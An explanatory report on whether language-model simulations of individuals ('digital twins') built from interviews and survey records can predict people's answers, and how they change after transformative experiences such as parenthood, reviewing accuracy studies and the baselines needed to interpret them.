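# Language-model simulations of individuals and the prediction of how their values would change

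## What a simulated person is and what it is asked to predict

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can use a record of one person's life and opinions to answer new questions in that person's place. Political scientists, psychologists and marketing researchers build these simulations mostly to estimate how people will respond to surveys and experiments. Companies have also begun to sell them. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that one vendor, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026.

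The same method could serve a private purpose. Suppose a 34-year-old woman is deciding whether to have a child. She can find out about the costs and the lost sleep, but she can't work out whether she would still care about her job and independence the way she does now. She gives a language model a long interview about her life and several hundred survey answers, and asks it to reply as she would five years after the birth. The reply sounds a lot like her, but how much she can learn from it depends on how the model produced it and what kind of prediction it is.

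### Putting a person into a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the words before it. This is a conditional distribution, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but the reverse is true after "Can you eat". Simulating people works the same way, with more text before the prediction. Researchers write a description of a person, called the persona, into the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. The persona changes the probability of every answer that follows.

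A persona can be as short as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example from *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Everything else about the man comes from what the training text associates with that description.

A persona can also be very long. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans over four sessions, about two and a half hours per person in total, on topics from personality and money to reasoning puzzles. They recorded every question each participant saw, the answer options and the person's answer. They held back some of the questions as a test and put the rest in the prompt as plain text, with an instruction to answer a new question "as if you are the individual described in the 'Persona Profile'". Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people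 in the same way in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Some researchers also give the simulation a memory that it consults and adds to as events unfold, and they call the result a generative agent.

None of this changes the model. Without the woman's record in the prompt, it is the same general-purpose system that everyone else uses.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen data, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Kinzinger and Hartmann count Centaur among the most thorough examples. Binz and colleagues made it by training an existing model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. These researchers have mostly fine-tuned models on data from many people rather than one, and Toubia and colleagues likewise used the records of 500 participants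 when they tried it. Such training can make a model better at predicting how people answer, but the details particular to our prospective mother would still have to come from her own record.

That record has gaps, however long it is. Kinzinger and Hartmann concede that no set of inputs fully captures a person and that every such simulation is therefore "lossy". The model will answer questions the record doesn't cover as readily as any others, and the wording may not show which parts of the reply are based on her interview and which on text about people like her.

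### Groups and individuals

Much of the early work was about groups rather than particular people. Argyle and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, could stand in for sections of the American public. They turned the demographic details of real respondents to national election surveys into short first-person backstories, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." They then had the model complete the text, for instance with four words to describe supporters of the other party. They called the simulated respondents a silicon sample.

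The method includes a correction. People who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of voters, so a model trained on their text will lean their way if left to itself. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of backstories from a representative survey and only the answers from the model:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B

Here V is a vote, P(B) is how common a backstory is in the real population, and P(V | B) is the model's probability of that vote given that backstory. The survey supplies the right weights, P(B), but cannot correct errors in P(V | B), so the estimate is only as good as the model's predictions of how people with a given background vote. Later practice follows the same outline. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers prompt a model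 with many personas, treat each reply as one draw from the people who fit that persona, and add up the replies.

Argyle and colleagues generated one silicon respondent for each human respondent, but they wrote that their idea of fidelity "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual". Suppose a hundred women share the same backstory and sixty of them vote for one candidate. A silicon sample in which sixty of the hundred simulated women vote for that candidate matches the group exactly. But the prompt for each woman was identical, so the prompts contained no information about which sixty voted that way.

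A digital twin, which attempts that harder job, is a language model given detailed data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. The name comes from engineering, and *Who are you?* (2026) notes that it was used in design and manufacturing long before language models. Some researchers prefer "clone". Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that a researcher with a thousand twins can combine them into any groups they like, but can't split a persona that stands for "women in their thirties with degrees" into individual women.

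So a good silicon sample is no evidence that the woman's twin resembles her. The two kinds of simulation also treat time differently. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which describes a simulated town of digital twins, calls demographic simulation cross-sectional because it captures a population's tendencies and does not follow anyone through life. The paper says that a simulation of a real individual has to model preferences that evolve. This is hard to do from a record collected in one month.

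### Attitudes, values and experiences that change them

A twin returns answers, but the woman wants to know about values, so this report distinguishes stated attitudes from values. A stated attitude is what a person says when asked about a belief, a preference or a value. A value is something a person cares about that guides her choices and that she would stand by on reflection.

Questionnaires about values collect stated attitudes. On one of the scales that Toubia and colleagues used, people rate 24 items, among them ambition, autonomy, loyalty and wealth, from 1 to 9 as "a guiding principle in my life". Our woman might give ambition an 8 because it does guide her life, or because she likes to think it does, even though she has turned down two promotions to stay near her friends. Her answer is real data either way, but a twin that predicts it has predicted only what she said.

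The event she is considering adds a further difficulty, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experience. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul, 2019) strictly defines such an experience as one that is both epistemically and personally transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative if it is new to the person and living through it teaches her what it is like, which no description could have done. It is personally transformative if it changes a core preference or her sense of what kind of person she is. Paul thinks the two are connected, since learning what something is like can change a person's preferences.

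Parenthood is Paul's leading real-life example. A new mother learns what her bond with this child is like, and her priorities may change as a result. Many new experiences teach people something without changing their priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting vegemite for the first time. The taster learns something that words could not teach her, but her goals probably stay the same.

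Whether an experience is transformative depends partly on the person's history. Some philosophers object that people can know a fair amount about parenthood beforehand, for example by bringing up a much younger brother or sister. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replies that having a child might not be transformative for such a person, because they have already had the relevant experience. Our woman's interview could record whether she has had such an experience.

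Paul, who bases a well-known argument about rational choice on this definition, also says that friends and experts can tell you what having a child was like for others, but not what it will be like for you. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of parents' writing about parenthood, and on Paul's view all of it is testimony about what having a child was like for others.

### Three prediction tasks

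"Predicting what someone would say" covers at least three tasks, though people who discuss simulations often speak of it as one ability. The tasks differ in what information a simulation needs and in how anybody could check the result.

The most common task is predicting a present answer. The person has already answered the question, and the simulation tries to reproduce that answer without seeing it, so researchers can check the result in seconds. Each answer can be split into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the deviation, which is how far this person's answer is from the average. If people rate ambition at 5 on average and a woman rates it at 8, her deviation is +3. A simulation can come fairly close to many people's answers by always returning something near the item mean, but only the deviation is specific to her. People are not perfectly consistent,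 so careful researchers ask the same people the same questions again some weeks later and measure how often the answers match. This test-retest agreement is a sensible benchmark, since nobody should expect a simulation to match a person's answers much more often than she repeats them herself.

Another task is predicting a response to a short message or event. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes the usual experiment. Some participants read a text or watch a short video, on vaccines for instance, while a control group does not, and the researchers then compare the two groups' opinions. The difference the intervention makes is called the treatment effect. This task looks closer to the woman's question because it involves change, but the change usually comes minutes after the message, and the experiment measures an average over a group. Each participant either saw the video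 or did not, so the experiment cannot directly show what the video did to any one of them.

The woman's question belongs to the remaining task, predicting a person's values after an experience they have not lived through. Researchers have no answer to hold back yet, and could check the prediction only after five years, if she has the child. The usual set-up may even hinder the prediction. Toubia and colleagues' prompt includes the instruction "Remain consistent with the persona's previous answers and stated characteristics", which is sensible for reproducing a present answer but odd for simulating someone whose priorities are about to change. A researcher could instead ask the model for an outside forecast of her answers, much as Anthis and colleagues suggest asking for an expert's prediction rather than a role-play. That would remove the instruction, but it would still be unclear what the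 forecast is based on. Anthis and colleagues list generalisation, by which they mean staying accurate in settings beyond existing scientific knowledge, among the field's unsolved problems, and they had much more modest extensions in mind than this one.

Long-running surveys provide some relevant data because they question the same people year after year, before and after they marry, move or have children. Kinzinger and Hartmann built their twins from one such survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has run for 41 years. They cite its record of life changes as one of its advantages, though they tested the twins on held-out questions. Such a panel shows what happened to other people who became parents. A simple calculation can sharpen the question of how much of that carries over to one woman.

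### An equation for change

value after = value before + average shift + personal shift

*Value before* is how much the person cares about something now, and *value after* is how much she cares about it after the experience. The *average shift* is the mean change among people who go through the experience. The *personal shift* is how much her change differs from that average.

Suppose the woman rates ambition at 8 today, and first-time mothers lower their rating by 1 on average over five years. Five years later, after having a child, she rates it at 5. Her total change is −3, of which −1 is the average shift and −2 is her personal shift. Her sister also starts at 8 and has a child, but still rates ambition at 8 five years later, so her personal shift is +1. A simulation given both women's initial ratings and the statistics on mothers would predict 7 for each, which is 2 too high for the woman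 and 1 too low for her sister.

Personal shifts are measured from the group's mean change, so they average to zero across the group. A forecaster who sets every personal shift to zero will therefore be right about mothers as a group but will not predict how any one mother will differ from the rest.

The split also depends on which group supplies the average. If mothers in the woman's own profession lower their rating by 2.5 on average, her personal shift shrinks from −2 to −0.5. The philosopher Sarah Moss has raised a related worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not know whether she will decline one cannot claim to know that her own chance is one half. The problem is harder for parenthood because nobody has a full list of the traits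 that matter.

The average shift is also not a treatment effect, because mothers followed for five years have also grown five years older, and people who choose to have children differ from those who do not. To isolate the effect of parenthood, researchers would need to compare parents with similar people who stayed childless, and no experiment randomly assigns people to have children.

The equation is a bookkeeping device, not a theory that minds hold values as numbers or that experiences work by adding to them. It cannot turn out false, because the personal shift is simply whatever remains after subtracting the other terms. It is useful because it makes people specify which term their evidence is about. In practice, the inputs are ratings, which are stated attitudes and vary even over short periods, so part of the woman's −2 may only be the inconsistency she would have shown over a fortnight.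 The subtraction also assumes that "ambition" means the same thing to her on both occasions, which may not be true if having a child teaches her something she could not have understood before.

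## The view that a detailed record makes a faithful simulation

A language model given only a woman's age, race and party can do little more than answer as a typical member of those groups would. Defenders of detailed records think this is the main flaw in most simulations and that researchers can fix it. They expect the model to answer much more like her if it is also given two hours of her talking about her childhood, work, faith and money.

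The strongest evidence for this view comes from Park and colleagues. In 2024 they reported that their simulations, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. That figure is now out of date, because they revised the study in autumn 2026 with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a stricter set of test questions.

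### Interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults through an online panel, with quotas so that the group roughly resembled the country. Each participant first spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read 99 scripted questions aloud and made up about 80 follow-up questions. Park and colleagues used a shortened version of a script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study of life in the United States, so that they wouldn't tailor the interview to their own test, even by accident. The script starts with the person's life story, moves on to family, neighbourhood, politics, health, religion and money, and ends with the question "What do you value the most in your life?"

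After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and completed a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers then made five simulations of every participant. One used only the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age. Another used a short paragraph of self-description. The other three used the interview transcript, the person's answers to other survey questions, or both. For each simulation, Claude read the record and predicted which options the person had chosen on up to four survey questions at a time. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's answer exactly.

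A simulation could do well on such a test just by copying. If the interview and the survey both include a question about marital status, a match proves very little. Park and colleagues therefore compared all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and dropped the 27 survey questions that had a near-duplicate in the interview, leaving 150. The interview simulation scored 69.4% without those 27 questions and would have scored 72.4% with them. They also removed each target question from the survey record but left related questions in. When the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, for instance, the record still included that person's view of sex between 14-to-16-year-olds.

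### Two ways to read the accuracy figures

The results are easy to misread, and much depends on what you compare them with. Two calculations are useful:

ratio to retest = accuracy ÷ retest agreement

share of the distance = (accuracy − most common answer) ÷ (retest agreement − most common answer)

Here "most common answer" is the accuracy of a predictor that ignores the individual and always gives the sample's most popular option.

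| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches | Ratio to retest | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

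Park and colleagues report ratios of 0.88 for the interview and 0.92 for the combined record, because they calculate the ratio for each person before averaging. Either way, the interview simulation appears to be most of the way to a perfect copy, but a predictor with no information about the woman already gets 75% on the same measure. The share of the distance is a better guide to how much the simulation captures about her in particular. The interview covers half the distance between the crowd's favourite answer and the person's own consistency, and the combined record covers two thirds.

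This baseline is slightly unfair to the simulations because it uses the most popular answers in the sample being tested, which Claude had no access to. When Park and colleagues instead used the most popular answers from the public 2022 survey, they got 56.3% on the 132 questions they could compare.

A simulation's accuracy can also exceed a person's retest agreement. Suppose a woman answers "agree" to a question nine times out of ten and "disagree" otherwise. Her answers on two occasions will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always says "agree" will be right 90% of the time. A faithful simulation could therefore score above the retest figure of 79.5%, and one that scored 79.5% might still have room to improve.

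Another pair of numbers needs similar care. On questions with ordered answers, such as "always wrong" to "not wrong at all", the combined simulation's predictions correlate 0.64 with people's answers. Park and colleagues raise this to 0.74 by correcting for inconsistency:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(people's consistency × the simulation's consistency)

The simulation's score of 0.74 is corrected for inconsistency in people's answers. It estimates how closely the predictions would track those answers if everyone were perfectly consistent. A perfect simulation would therefore score 1, so 0.74 should be compared with 1 rather than with 0.76, the correlation between people's own answers across the two weeks.

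The record still makes a large difference, which is the main finding. Knowing five demographic facts about a person (age, race, gender, party and ideology) barely improves on knowing nothing, mainly because those facts contain little information about individual opinions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' demographics and their answers to the very questions in the test, and it still reached only 62.2%. A conventional statistical method with the same five facts reached 62.1%. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on full interviews and survey answers raised its score from 69.0% to 75.2%.

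Defenders can also point to how little preparation the main simulations needed. The best conventional method in the study used decision trees, which learn patterns such as "people who answered A and B usually answer C". The trees scored 72.6% using each person's other survey answers and about 840 other participants' answers to each target question. Claude scored 72.8% using the combined record and none of those participants' answers. This matters for questions that nobody has answered yet, because decision trees would have nothing to learn from.

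### Personality

The personality questionnaire measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To predict a trait, Park and colleagues removed all the person's answers about that trait from the record. The interview simulation's trait scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's actual scores, and the combined simulation's had a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.73 when using demographics. People's own scores two weeks later had a correlation of 0.95 with their original scores.

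These correlations describe the shape of one person's profile, for example whether she scores higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. Many people's profiles have a similar shape, so the demographic simulation could reach 0.73 even though its average error was no smaller than if it had predicted the sample mean for everybody. For the woman's twin, it matters more whether the simulation can tell people apart on a single trait. By that measure, the interview simulation's correlation is 0.56, compared with 0.86 when people retake the test themselves.

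The average errors show much the same pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, predicting the sample mean for everyone gives an error of 0.65, and people differ from their own earlier scores by 0.30. The interview simulation's error is 0.57, which closes a little under a quarter of the gap between those two figures. Adding survey answers lowers the error to 0.47, which closes about half of it. An interview seems to be better at revealing which of a person's traits stand out than how strong those traits are.

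### What the model gets from an interview

In an exploratory test, Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the interview transcript, equivalent to 96 minutes out of 120. Accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the personality correlation from 0.83 to 0.80. They also had a model turn the interviews into bullet-point summaries that kept the facts but not the manner of speaking. Accuracy with the summaries was 68.7%, so most of the benefit comes from what people say rather than how they say it.

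This helps anyone who wants to build a twin from less data, but it weakens the idea that a longer record will keep making the twin more faithful. Restoring the 96 deleted minutes of interview added 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 points gained by adding a different kind of information, survey answers, to the complete interview. Park and colleagues suspect that once the model has the facts relevant to a question, further details don't change its prediction much. But the deletions were random, so the remaining fifth still covered many topics. An interview stopped after the first 24 minutes might have done worse, because that part of the script covers little besides the person's life story, family and friends.

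Park and colleagues identify two processes behind the interview's success, retrieval and inference. In retrieval, the model finds the answer in the transcript, perhaps in the reply to a question on another subject. For example, a participant asked about her health might say she is too ill to work, which also answers whether she has a job. In inference, the model combines what the person said with general knowledge. For example, it can infer that a full-time student probably has no boss, even if the interviewer never asked about one.

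To see how much each process could contribute, the researchers had Claude read the transcripts of 200 participants and mark which of each person's 150 survey answers the transcript stated or implied. On average, a transcript stated 10.5% of the answers outright, and stated or implied 41.4%. Transcripts stated or implied 70% of the answers about facts and behaviour. For social and moral attitudes, they stated or implied only 24% of the answers, and stated just 1% outright. An interview therefore gives the model the least direct evidence about a person's values.

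Some of the inferences also depend on what similar people think, more than they first appear to. Claude inferred one participant's opinion on the death penalty from a remark in their interview about being "very liberal or progressive." That works because most people who describe themselves that way oppose the death penalty, but it would be wrong about a progressive who supports executions and never mentioned it.

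Retrieval and inference don't fully explain the interview simulation's advantage over the demographic one. It was still 5 points ahead on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. Park and colleagues conclude that some other process also contributes, but they have not identified it.

### Evidence from other records

Park and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject. Three of them founded Simile, which sells such simulations, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Their commercial interest is a reason to check whether other records lead to similar results.

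Toubia and colleagues' Twin-2K-500 dataset is a useful comparison because it is public and its test questions differ in kind from those in the record. Its participants answered 279 personality questions, 85 questions testing cognitive ability and 34 about economic preferences such as patience and risk. The held-back test questions came from 16 classic experiments on errors of judgement, including whether people let money they have already spent affect their next decision. The record has no near-identical question that would supply a twin's answer to that. Two weeks after the third session, Toubia and colleagues repeated the experiments to measure how consistent people's answers were.

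Kinzinger and Hartmann report that these twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% of people's own consistency. Like the 87% for the interview simulation, that ratio is hard to interpret without the score for a predictor that ignores the individual. They note that in a later set of 19 studies, twins given the full record did hardly better than twins given only demographics.

Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether a record has to be purpose-built by making their own twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which exists to study German households. Its 2023 round alone has more than 900 questions and answers per person. They built twins of 500 participants and tested them on 183 held-out questions. They tried 60 set-ups, combining three freely available models with different amounts of the record, different ways of presenting it, and an option to reason step by step before answering.

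To vary how much of the record the prompt held, they ranked the questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread over the options. A yes/no question has the most entropy when people split evenly, and very little when 98% say yes, since a person's answer is then usually easy to guess. Adding more questions kept improving the twins, but the gains shrank once the prompt held the most informative three quarters. With the complete record, every model was also more accurate when given the raw questions and answers instead of a written summary of the person.

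The best accuracy was 78.8%, which isn't directly comparable with the lower figures Park and colleagues report for simulations, because Kinzinger and Hartmann give partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that says 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.833. A twin that always picks the middle of the scale will never score below 0.5 on such a question, and will often score much higher. It is harder to do well this way on their other measure, which is how accurately the twins rank people on each question, from the lowest answer to the highest. The best correlation there was 0.590, where 1 would be a perfect ordering, which is clear evidence that the twins distinguish between individuals but often get the order wrong.

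Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, used a European survey of people aged 50 and over to simulate respondents in France, Germany and Spain. They did this once with only seven demographic facts and once with about 175 survey answers added. Their main questions were about retirement, such as how much financial risk people would accept and how likely they thought they were to be working full-time after 63. Ten more covered subjects such as health, memory and job satisfaction.

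The longer record improved individual predictions on 14 of the 15 questions and made no difference on the other. On the question about working after 63, the correlation between simulated and real answers rose from 0.08 to 0.28. The overall distribution of answers also became more realistic. To match the real distribution, researchers would have had to move an average of 42% of the simulated answers to a different option with demographics alone, compared with 28% with the full record.

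The record also made the simulations' skill at arithmetic more realistic. One question was how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. The demographic simulations almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420, but real respondents often did not. A faithful simulation has to make the same mistakes as the person, and adding the survey answers brought the model somewhat closer to doing so.

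But unlike Claude, these twins did not match a conventional method. Garzón and colleagues trained a random forest, a relative of the decision trees in Park and colleagues' study, on other respondents' answers to each target question. It predicted individuals better than the twins did on 11 of the 15 questions. The language model may explain some of this. Privacy rules kept the survey data off commercial services, so the researchers had to run a small model on their own machines. However, they withheld only the target question and left closely related ones in the record, which they acknowledge may have helped the twins. The study is also not fully independent of Park and colleagues', because Michael Bernstein and Jonne Kamphorst worked on both.

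### What defenders infer

Defenders infer from these studies that a person's opinions, habits and circumstances are related closely enough for a model to predict many of them from the others. I think the survey evidence supports that much well, but richer records did not improve predictions in the economic games.

They also have some reason to expect further progress. With Claude in place of GPT-4o, the share of the distance that an interview covers rose from 31% to 50%, and from 45% to 67% with survey answers included. The people and their 2024 interviews were the same, so the improvement came from the model.

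A bolder inference extends the simulation from questions the person hasn't answered yet to events she hasn't lived through. Park and colleagues mention, among the possible uses of simulation in general, "understanding how sudden exogenous shocks might impact us" before any real data exist. They caution, however, that their own results do not establish that simulated observations can replace human ones.

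In all four datasets, every target was an answer the person could already give, even when the question was about the future. When a 58-year-old estimates her chance of working after 63, she reports what she expects now, so a twin that reproduces her estimate has not predicted whether she will actually be working. Garzón and colleagues included one question about change, which asked people whether their memory was better, the same or worse than at their last interview. On this question alone, 175 survey answers predicted individual responses no better than demographics did. One question is limited evidence, but the result suggests that a good description of someone today may not contain the information needed to say how she has changed.

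Park and colleagues deliberately left change out of their design. They chose a two-week gap partly because few attitudes should shift in that time, which makes the retest a fair measure of consistency. Even so, the simulations did slightly worse when scored against the second set of answers. The combined simulation dropped from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic one dropped by only 0.1 percentage points. One plausible reason is that the record and the first answers came from the same occasion, so both reflected the person's mood or habits of answering at the time.

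If our prospective mother sat for this interview today, she would end it by saying what she values most, and her twin could use that answer from the transcript. But none of these studies compared a twin's answers with those a person gave after an event such as a birth.

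## The view that simulations mostly return the average answer

People answer many survey questions similarly, so anyone who knows the usual answers can predict a stranger's answers fairly well. Sceptics think this accounts for most of what digital twins get right. They think a language model starts with a rough estimate of what people tend to say, and a long record about one person moves its answers only slightly towards that person's own.

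The sceptics accept that the record has some effect, but they think the usual ways of scoring a twin make the effect look bigger than it is.

### Nineteen new studies

Their best-known evidence is the set of 19 studies that Kinzinger and Hartmann mention, which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The researchers invited back the participants from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which several of the researchers had helped build, and 1,784 took part. The topics included privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered the 164 outcomes they would measure. Many of the materials were new, which reduced the risk that the results were already in the model's training text.

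Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt, and it answered the same new questions as that person. Peng and colleagues scored the twins' answers mainly by accuracy and correlation. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, as in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study. They calculated correlation across participants for each outcome to measure whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

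| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 because even answers that miss by a lot get substantial partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, that score means missing by about 2.2 points on average. GPT-4.1 with no information about the person scores 0.734, almost nine tenths of the way from random answers to the full twin. Adding more than 500 of the person's answers about their personality, abilities and preferences raises the score by 0.014. The full twin scores only 0.002 higher than a model given 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance.

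The correlations show more benefit from the record, since they rise each time information is added. But a correlation of 0.197 is still low, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Even with no personal information, the model's correlation is above zero, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

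Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation across all versions was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at its minimum randomness setting. Twins did relatively badly on political outcomes and on questions where people may want to make a good impression. People could easily want to make a good impression when asked how much they value loyalty or wealth.

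### How an average can score well

A simulation can score highly without distinguishing between people. Suppose our prospective mother, her sister and a neighbour each rate two values from 1 to 9, and a simulation predicts each value's mean rating for all three.

| | Loyalty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 9 | 3 |
| Her sister | 8 | 5 |
| The neighbour | 7 | 4 |
| Prediction for everyone | 8 | 4 |

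Four of the six predictions miss by 1 point and the other two are exactly right, so the average error is 0.67. The scale covers 8 points, which makes the accuracy 1 − 0.67 ÷ 8, or about 0.92. But the simulation contains no information about any of the three people, so it would make the same predictions if you swapped their names.

A correlation can mislead in the same way. Together, the six predictions correlate 0.93 with the real answers because all three people care more about loyalty than wealth, and the simulation predicts this. But the predictions for loyalty alone are the same for all three people, so their correlation with the real answers is undefined. Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

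Correlations across questions are therefore usually higher than correlations across people. Nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others, and a model can learn which are which from general text. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported a correlation calculated across questions for each participant, which Peng and colleagues give as one reason it was much higher. The personality results in the revised study show the same gap.

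A simulation can also rank people correctly while getting their answers wrong. Suppose another simulation predicts every answer in the table 2 points too low, so that the woman gets 7 and 1, her sister 6 and 3, and the neighbour 5 and 2. Its accuracy is only 0.75, but it puts the three people in the right order on both questions. Peng and colleagues found something similar for one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control. Replacing the demographic facts with the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A twin like this could show that the woman cares more about loyalty than her sister does, but not how much she cares about it.

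### What is left after subtracting the average

The table suggests subtracting the item mean before scoring. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) did this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* with four public datasets: Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, Twin-2K-500, the election survey that Argyle and colleagues used, and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. This adjustment had been rare. Of 52 empirical papers they reviewed that used simulated answers, only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and all six used scores on which a constant prediction can do well.

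The first of the method's three steps splits each answer into the item mean and a deviation from it, as at the beginning of this report. In the table, the woman's deviations are +1 for loyalty and −1 for wealth. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from both the human answers and the predictions. They then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations to get the share of the variation in people's deviations that the predictions account for. That share was 4.4% in the 19 studies, 5.3% in Twin-2K-500, 10.8% in the election survey and 1.8% in SocSci210.

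These shares are small, but they reflect real information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions in the 19 studies to other participants 10,000 times. The share was 4.4% when predictions were matched to the right participants, and it never exceeded 0.04% when they were reassigned.

They also tested the item mean, the average of other participants' answers to the same question, as a rival predictor. It was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, the item mean reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins. Toubia and colleagues' result lacked this baseline, and their 88% looks much less impressive next to it.

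Jia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, excluded a similar baseline from their test because calculating it requires the answers that a simulation is supposed to predict. This objection is reasonable for a survey that nobody has run, since the average answer to each question is still unknown and a model that can estimate it is useful. Across 133 questions from the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's average answers correlated 0.77 with the human averages. The objection is a weaker defence of a digital twin, because people want a twin to predict how an individual differs from the average.

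A different excuse for the twins is people's inconsistency, which no simulation could predict. Ahn and colleagues' second step measures how much of the variation it accounts for:

deviation = stable signal + noise

Stable signal is the part of a deviation that persists when the person answers again, and noise is the part that changes. One answer can't separate them, but Twin-2K-500 participants answered 49 suitable questions twice, about four weeks apart. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the two answers have only the stable signal in common, and therefore:

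correlation between the two sets of deviations = variance of stable signal ÷ total variance of deviations

The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variation is stable and 38.8% is noise. No predictor could account for more than the stable part, and the twins accounted for 5.3% of the variation, less than a tenth of that maximum. Inconsistency therefore explains only part of the twins' failure.

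The third step divides up the stable part:

stable signal = general tendency + question-specific difference

Some people give higher numbers than others to almost everything, and Ahn and colleagues treat this as a general tendency. In the invented table, the woman's deviations of +1 and −1 average out to zero. She has no general tendency, so everything distinctive about her lies in which value she rates higher than other people do. Her sister's deviations are 0 and +1, so she has a general tendency of +0.5, and question-specific differences of −0.5 for loyalty and +0.5 for wealth. (This assumes that both women would give the same answers again.)

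In the real data, the general tendency accounts for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points and question-specific differences for the other 54.8. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific differences. People's own answers from a few weeks earlier recovered 58% of the question-specific differences, nearly six times as much as the model. They fell short of 100% because the earlier answers contained noise too.

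The figure of one tenth is an average over very different questions. On ten questions about which policies people support, the model recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific differences. On 29 others it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers to them were almost as stable as their answers to the policy questions. Twin-2K-500's test questions come largely from experiments on judgement, and people's personality scores and party may be weak predictors of how they respond to those.

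Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it. But they also trained a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that gives each earlier answer a weight, on the same records and on other participants' answers to each target question. It accounted for 15.4% of the variation in deviations in Twin-2K-500, roughly three times as much as the language model, and 9.0% in the 19 studies, roughly twice as much. The records evidently contain more information about individuals than the model extracts, although the regression had the advantage of learning from other people's answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) similarly argues that part of the difficulty in Twin-2K-500 is working out which earlier answers bear on a new question, and in which direction.

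### Whose average the models return

A twin's answer tends to resemble the model's idea of someone of the same age, sex, education, religion and party, so "the average answer" is a slightly misleading name for it. Peng and colleagues measured how far the full-record twins' answers were from other answers, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a question. The distance was 0.252 to the real person's answers, 0.175 to those from GPT-4.1 with no personal information, and 0.132 to those from simulations that had only the 14 demographic facts.

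Simulations can get even the average answer wrong. The digital twins' mean answer to a question missed the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). Peng and colleagues estimate that averaging the answers of about ten randomly chosen people would give a similar error. Some errors consistently went in one direction. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more comfortable with hiring by algorithm. They were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

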